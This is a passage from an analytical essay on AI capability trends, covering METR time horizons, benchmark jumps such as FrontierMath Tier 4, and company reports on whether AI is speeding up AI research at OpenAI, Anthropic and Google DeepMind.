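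METR accepts much of this. It says that agents did worse on its messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when researchers judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Its two-hour tasks are those a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

These criticisms apply most strongly to using a time horizon to measure how much of a job AI can do. They matter less for the trend if messiness always shortens the horizon by the same factor, because AI would then improve at real work at the same rate, but with a delay. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the trend is a much less reliable guide to progress on real work. METR said in 2025 that it did not know which was true.

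Data from inside AI companies give some indication of whether ability spreads. Naam compared 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that the same models' ECI scores would predict on METR's tasks. The predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks performance on real work is improving more slowly than that, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October.

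OpenAI's success rates look more encouraging. It estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures may not conflict with Naam's. If we draw an S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, a little slower than METR's trend but still fast. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed.

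This calculation is rough because it fits each curve to only two points and extends it to tasks far shorter than two hours. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. Still, the calculation suggests that performance on messy work can keep up at one standard of success and lag at a stricter one. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown by similar factors.

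### Judgment in METR's November 2026 update

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the usual test with much longer tasks and added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

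Models can do the philosophy task by reading and writing alone. Poor mouse control or a missing software tool therefore can't explain the result, so the weakness is probably in judgment. But the result depends on whose assessment of an argument counts as correct, and thoughtful people often disagree about philosophy.

Neither task shows whether judgment is improving, because that would require results from several generations of models on the same work. Counting useful evaluations can also hide progress, since AI designs could go from hopeless to nearly good enough while the count stayed at zero. Grading the designs on a scale would show improvement sooner. The update is strong evidence that judgment lags behind coding, but not that judgment has stopped improving.

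### From simple errors to taste

Users describe a similar change in where models fail. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 mostly involved taste and judgment and were harder to describe than earlier simple errors, such as advising someone to walk to a repair shop when they needed to take their car there.

Mollick gave the model work from several fields. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games. It did this on the first attempt, without public instructions. He also asked it to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before cities asked for bids. It read public agendas from 201 local governments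 to produce the first issues.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced that plan, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened. The result therefore shows that the model can plan a business, but doesn't show whether it can run one.

Fable's clearest weakness appeared when Mollick asked it to recreate a 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable researched the course, built a website covering 35 major works, and had other agents criticise the writing and check its claims against sources. Mollick found no major factual errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which visitors rang bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them.

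The AI fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself. It could evidently produce better work, but it couldn't see that the work needed improving. Its fact-checkers could compare each claim with a source, but they had no such way to check whether a reader would enjoy the site.

Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress in coding came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, not from larger models. If he is right, progress should spread most easily to work that has similar checks. The literature project used fact-checking, and its facts were accurate.

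The same weakness could hold back many areas at once. Designing an evaluation, scoring an argument and making a course enjoyable are very different tasks, but all require recognising good work without an answer key. Weak areas could catch up together if one improvement in judgment helped with all three, but they would catch up one at a time if judgment has to be learned separately in each field, as Narayanan's argument about experience suggests. We can't tell which is right from Mollick's examples, and Mollick was sometimes unsure whether the model had poor taste, different taste or unclear instructions.

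Higher peak ability also doesn't always make a model more useful. In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he continued to rely mostly on Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression of a new model, but strength in one area apparently did not spread to others even within a single release.

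### How the choice of tests affects the answer

Researchers often choose tests because current models fail them. This makes AI look more uneven than it would on an ordinary sample of work, and it can also make weak areas seem to catch up when they haven't. Suppose a model has the same true ability on 100 tests, but its scores vary by chance around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers publish only the ten tests with the lowest scores, the model's average on those will be about 32%. A second model that is no better, but whose scores vary independently, will average about 50% on the same ten tests, so it will seem to have gained 18 points in a weak area.

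Publishing a test that exposes an embarrassing weakness also gives developers a reason to fix it, and scores can then rise very fast, as they did on FrontierMath. Such a rise shows that the ability could improve, but not that it would have improved without that attention, or that weaknesses that no benchmark measures are improving too.

Other choices about which benchmarks to build make progress look more even than it is. METR points out that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes the same kind of task easy to train on. Benchmark creators may prefer subjects in which they expect progress soon after publication. Both habits would fill the data with fast-improving areas and leave out those that aren't improving.

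Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing tasks according to how much time people spend on them, before looking at any model's scores, and then tracking the same tasks for several years. The list would include management and nursing, and it would be expensive to score because someone would have to judge how well a model had handled a dispute between colleagues or a frightened patient.

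## Whether past advances were general jumps

Until someone tracks such a list, evidence about sudden gains has to come from existing tests and the history of other technologies. Test scores should jump in many unrelated areas at once if a general ability suddenly improves, but in one area at a time if each area has its own limits.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept updating until 2020, compares each technological advance with the trend before it and expresses the difference in years:

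jump = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose the record was 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reached 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Before AI Impacts finished its survey of past trends, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare. They look less rare in the finished survey, where 20 of the 38 trends contained at least one. But the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this as a loose upper bound. Only 20 of the 88 jumps they found were clear breaks from a well-established trend. On average, about 1.4% of new data points were clear breaks of more than a century's progress.

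An advance can be a jump on one measure and not on another. By this method, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a 351-year jump in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but range was their weak ability, and their speed didn't affect this record until one of them could fly the whole way.

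Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. But that is a very high threshold in such a fast-moving field. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores now rise by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. That is more than twice the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from early 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. Jumps in AI are easier to compare in months.

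### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Jason Wei, who later made the argument about verification, and his co-authors drew attention to abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the small models' results. They called these abilities emergent. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

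Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, and the probability p of getting each digit right rises steadily across a series of models. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
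| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

Each model gets ten percentage points more digits right than the last. But a researcher who gives no credit for partly correct answers would see almost no progress across the first three models and a large jump in the last two. On a test of only 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero.

Schaeffer and co-authors found that arithmetic scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly when answers could earn partial credit. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

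This explains the jumps, but they still matter. An accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the whole-answer score is the better measure of usefulness. The partial score is better for anticipating improvement, but researchers have to know what to give partial credit for, which is easy for digits and much harder for something like a research plan.

### Reasoning models

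OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up around then. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Checking predictions matters because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly.

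Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

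When o1-mini came out, the ECI trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the older line. The older line had been rising by about 6 points a year, so the initial jump was equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The AI Impacts formula gives about two years because it uses only earlier models, and the best score had risen by only 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

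The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary V3, so comparing the two is cleaner. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 140, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate.

Reasoning training therefore seems to have produced a fairly broad jump, though probably a smaller one in knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues found depends mostly on model size. The faster trend added nearly 8 extra points a year, so within about seven months it had contributed more than the jump's 4.7 points.

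The two lines make the date of the change look more certain than it is. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the index reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but the simulated data had a single clean break. In reality, developers were changing their training methods and letting models reason for longer at around the same time.

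GPT-4 may be a better candidate for a general jump. The March 2023 version scored 126 on the ECI, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, whereas o1 led for a little over three months. However, GPT-4 is the first leading model in the standard ECI data, so there is no earlier trend for converting its jump into years of progress.

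### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Hacking involves at least two skills. One is finding a flaw, such as a missing check on the length of a file name. The other is exploiting it, for instance by writing a long file name that makes the program run the attacker's commands.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. As Marcus pointed out, Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI. Its 80% time horizon of just over three hours was about twice the previous best, a gain that would take nearly four months at the latest pace METR measured. The evidence suggests a jump in exploiting flaws, perhaps a smaller one in software generally, and none in overall ability.

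All-or-nothing scoring may have enlarged the jump, since an exploit usually takes several steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes a later test in which models tried to exploit flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an exploit took ten equally difficult steps, this sevenfold gain would require success on each step to rise from 75% to 91%, which is still a big improvement but a much less dramatic one.

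### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, which can take experts days or weeks to solve, and a computer checks the answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported.

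The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the odds of a right answer had grown at a constant rate. At 5%, a model gets one problem right for every 19 it gets wrong. Astra got 40 right and one wrong. The odds have to double about every six weeks to go from 1:19 to 40:1 in 14 months.

| Model | Released | Score | Score at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | By July 2025 | About 5% | 5% |
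| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | 98% |

Most scores are fairly close to the curve, except GPT-5.4 Pro's. A change to the test may explain much of the 50-point gain that its score implies between March and June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven others. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it failed all the faulty ones, it solved about 60% of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also notes that models got ten times as much room to reason from November 2025, so the earliest scores are not fully comparable with later ones.

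OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which could have helped its models, but there was no sign of this in March. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25% of those it could, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Tier 4 results therefore show very fast progress in mathematics, but probably less of a sudden jump than the raw scores suggest. Progress elsewhere was uneven. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Epoch AI) gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's overall ECI score was 166, close to the existing trend's prediction of about 165. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4 but less than one point higher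 on LifeSciBench, a biology test on which both scored around 60%.

Astra did worse than Sol on some office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra scored about 45 rating points lower on a test covering 44 occupations. On the usual rating scale, its work would beat Sol's in about 44% of comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps per task, so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

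Astra did make one jump that is hard to explain by scoring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They roughly estimate Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. If it is near the middle of that range, Astra arrived about three years ahead of their prediction. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The gains were largest on puzzles and other tasks that need many sequential steps.

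Astra also did unusually well on ARC-AGI-3, where models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software and 62.7% with the standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The lower figure is still about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5. Astra's jump therefore extended beyond mathematics, but it seems to have been concentrated in abstract, step-by-step reasoning.

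Some advances look like jumps because nobody had asked earlier models the right question. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open math problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of the same results, that non-sofic groups exist. At least part of that ability therefore existed in earlier models before anyone noticed it.

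A saturated test can also make progress look more complete than it is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems up to $300 of computing for each. Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. On this harder test, the same model's progress looks early rather than nearly complete.

### Steady progress and sudden defeat in chess

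People often notice an AI ability only when it overtakes them, and this can happen quickly even when the ability grows steadily. Chess is the clearest example. A player's Elo rating predicts results through the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is how far the player's rating is above the opponent's. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the best chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2007, was worth a little over five years.

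Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and starts 200 points behind the human champion. The table shows its chances of winning a single game and a 25-game match, ignoring draws.

| Year | Rating difference | Wins a game | Wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 24% | Under 1% |
| 2 | −100 | 36% | 7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | +100 | 64% | 93% |
| 8 | +200 | 76% | Over 99% |

Over eight years, the program goes from almost certain to lose the match to almost certain to win it, with most of the change in the middle four. Someone who followed only the matches would think it had suddenly become much better at chess, although they could have predicted the result years earlier from its ratings.

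Programmers had a similar experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Earlier coding agents had often needed so much correction that they saved experienced developers little time, but many developers now began to give agents whole tasks. Yet Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the ECI, about four points below the trend for leading models. It had probably become good enough at coding that developers could check its work faster than they could write the code themselves.

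This differs from the threshold Yudkowsky and Soares expect, past which the rating itself would rise sharply. The chess program still gains only 50 points a year after it matches the champion.

### Faster trends and local jumps

The evidence in this record is strongest for faster trends. The ECI, time horizons and mathematics scores all began to rise more quickly in 2024. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now improves its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, which would be another example. A jump and a faster trend can also happen together, as they did with superconductors. In 1987, the temperature at which a new superconductor worked was 140 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts found that progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

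There is also good evidence of jumps in single areas or in groups of related abilities, such as Mythos's skill at exploiting flaws and Astra's unwritten reasoning. These jumps are consistent with abilities advancing separately, but they don't show that each ability has its own limit.

The evidence for general jumps is weaker. Among the advances that can be compared with an earlier trend, the first reasoning models come closest to a general jump, but their gain was equal to somewhere between nine months and two years of progress, and it does not appear on at least one coding test. This is evidence against large general jumps being a normal part of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence against a jump at a threshold that no model has reached.

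A large general jump should be visible on the ECI. On Epoch AI's trend, a new leading model in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. A score well above 175 would be a surprise, especially if it came from gains in many unrelated subjects. But models already get nearly everything right on many of the index's benchmarks, so Epoch AI would need enough harder tests to measure the jump's size.

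## Whether automating AI research would remove the other bottlenecks

A large general jump could come from many discoveries in quick succession rather than one. If AI took over the research that improves AI, it could make those discoveries and use them to fix its own weaknesses. Developers call this recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

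If those models are right, strength in AI research alone could be enough to remove the other bottlenecks. An AI that was excellent at AI research but unreliable and poor at legal work could work on fixing each of those weaknesses in turn. To outsiders, this might look like one general ability suddenly improving, even if every ability had its own limit.

But AI research is also a job with many parts. It takes ideas, code, chips, experiments and someone who can tell a promising result from a fluke. Any part that AI can't speed up could hold back the rest.

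### How research could speed itself up

In July 2026, METR (2026) published a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The study uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of training, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder further progress gets as efficiency rises. Suppose AI does all the research, and R grows in proportion to A because more efficient training produces more or better AI researchers. Then A's growth rate is proportional to A^(1 − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the previous one.

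| β | If one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.5 | 17, 24 and 34 months |

If β is below 1, progress keeps getting faster until something outside the equation stops it. METR found that while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% speed-up took about the same amount of human work, which implies that β is close to zero. However, this finding covers only one doubling of speed on a small model, and METR doubts that the amount of work would stay so stable over a wider range.

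Whether R would grow with A is at least as uncertain. R includes only useful research, so a thousand extra AI researchers would add little to it if they were all waiting for the same chips.

### Compute, experiments and judgment

OpenAI raised this problem in its September 2026 report on how AI was changing its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that tasks that are hard to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Compute could also matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

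Suppose a research project takes ten days: two for planning, three for coding and five for running experiments. If AI makes the planning and coding 100 times faster, the project takes just over five days, so by Amdahl's law it is only about twice as fast. The team could run several projects at once, but it would need more chips.

Researchers can work around a shortage of chips in two ways. They can reduce the compute each experiment needs, as the speedrun's contributors did when they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. They can also choose better experiments. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, and better judgment raises that to one in five, progress doubles with the same chips. Good judgment can partly replace compute, but only if the AI has it or people have time to supply it.

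The main bottleneck seems to depend on the size of the model. One speedrun contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent a total of only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. With leading models, researchers may need to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a change to pretraining works.

At OpenAI, compute may be scarcer than people. For its November report, the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. They apparently valued a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues, although the trades were hypothetical.

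### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

In September, OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents still needed someone to step in more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

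In OpenAI's November report, AI agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but success rates still ranged from 25% to 79% by type of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for some broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

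The agents also succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. This weakness is important because an AI would probably have to build many such environments to fix its own weak abilities.

OpenAI warns that some of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from changes in what researchers asked agents to do. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 80% on monitoring tasks and 20% on coding tasks. If monitoring grew from 5% of the tasks to 43%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That would be a drastic change in seven months, so a shift in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as agents improved, which would make the true gain larger than the reported one.

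Use of the agents grew faster than their success rate. Between May and October, daily agent time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI can't tell from these figures how much faster the science advanced, because they measure how much work went into research. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had more compute then as well as better agents.

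People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea began working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

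These accounts come from a few people's memories, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. Still, they suggest that AI has started to contribute more to research judgment, at least in pretraining. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that people had to check closely before using it at a larger scale.

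### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated more directly whether AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Its report, which Mowshowitz quotes, uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on training, computing costs and who contributed to each advance.

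METR says it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing more of the research. Epoch AI, for example, linked the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes the first of these models, but later improvements in training could have had a similar effect.

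Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR has given several reasons to distrust such answers. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) noted that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, which would raise their speed more than the value of their work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing.

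But a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If work that used to take 55% of a project's time became 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would be about twice as fast. The rest might include waiting for experiments.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Other METR researchers disagree.

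Suppose, as a simplification, that research output is √(code × other work). With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the amount of useful code rises only fourfold, and output doubles.

Weak links would make the eightfold increase in merged code more impressive. If extra code were useless without more ideas and experiments, engineers would have little reason to merge so much of it unless those had increased too. This assumes that engineers merge code because they need it, which may not be true when AI makes code so easy to produce.

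Outsiders can't settle these questions because parts of METR's report are redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

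Full access might not settle them either. METR wrote in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's speedrun study measured how well AI could improve training without human help. It introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent produces more improvement than the person only at smaller budgets.

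METR first estimated the cost of human work by interviewing two of the speedrun's most active contributors and asking an AI model to judge the effort behind each record. It concluded that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

It then ran six AI models, starting from the March 2026 record, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running costs and experiments. METR retested their solutions many times, because a lucky run can look like an improvement. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had produced no real speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 produced one of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

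The table shows how much the horizons of the two best models depend on the estimate for people.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even a horizon of several thousand dollars is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that had gone into the speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to the speedrun's progress.

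Even if an agent does better than a person with $1,000, two runs don't give twice the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks the apples there, leaving few for a second run. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 solutions, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, and especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

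A company may not be able to automate AI research just by running more agents. If the agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, running more of them will use those up sooner, and the next advance will depend on people or on an agent with a new ability.

The results already look dated, though. The Decoder points out in its article on the new metric that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which came out by July. The starting record also included at least one improvement made by AI, which left the agents fewer easy gains. But developers may have trained their models on the speedrun, which would make the agents look better than they are at unfamiliar research.

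METR also didn't measure people and AI working together, which is how most companies use AI in research. A person could choose a promising direction and leave the agent to test dozens of settings. METR would expect the two together to do better than either alone if people used AI well, but an earlier study by some of its researchers found that AI can make people less productive.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

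In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people had to contribute to about 88% of code changes, possibly because most of the remaining work is deciding what the code should do and checking it. The share of changes that agents handled entirely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

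Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and compute.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, telling the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). By then Google had released Argon and three other Gemini 4 models.

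Kavukcuoglu didn't explain how the company used self-improvement or how much it had contributed, and the head of a company that sells AI has a reason to emphasise what it can do. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that the interview also credited decisions and investments from six or seven months earlier, along with Google's control of its own chips and data centres. AI has certainly helped with parts of this work. In 2025, for example, Google's AlphaEvolve agent made a key component of Gemini's architecture 23% faster, but that doesn't make the whole research process 23% faster.

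### How far the reports conflict

The three companies' figures appear to disagree about how much progress has accelerated.

| Company | Measure | Periods compared | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own version of the ECI, including unreleased models | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Index of 92 tests | Before and after 1 April 2026 | 1.3, possibly due to chance |
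| OpenAI | Its own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's | Since August 2025, compared with since late 2024 | 1.2 |

The OpenAI ratio is the least reliable because it divides the company's figure of 16.4 points a year by Epoch AI's 14, and the two figures cover overlapping periods. Much of any acceleration since August 2025 would therefore raise both.

Google DeepMind's choice of date could also make an acceleration look smaller than it was. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubled in October 2025, and its researchers compared the six months after April 2026 with the 18 months before. The earlier period would contain 12 slow months and six fast ones, for an average of 1.33 times the original rate, so the later period would look only 1.5 times as fast.

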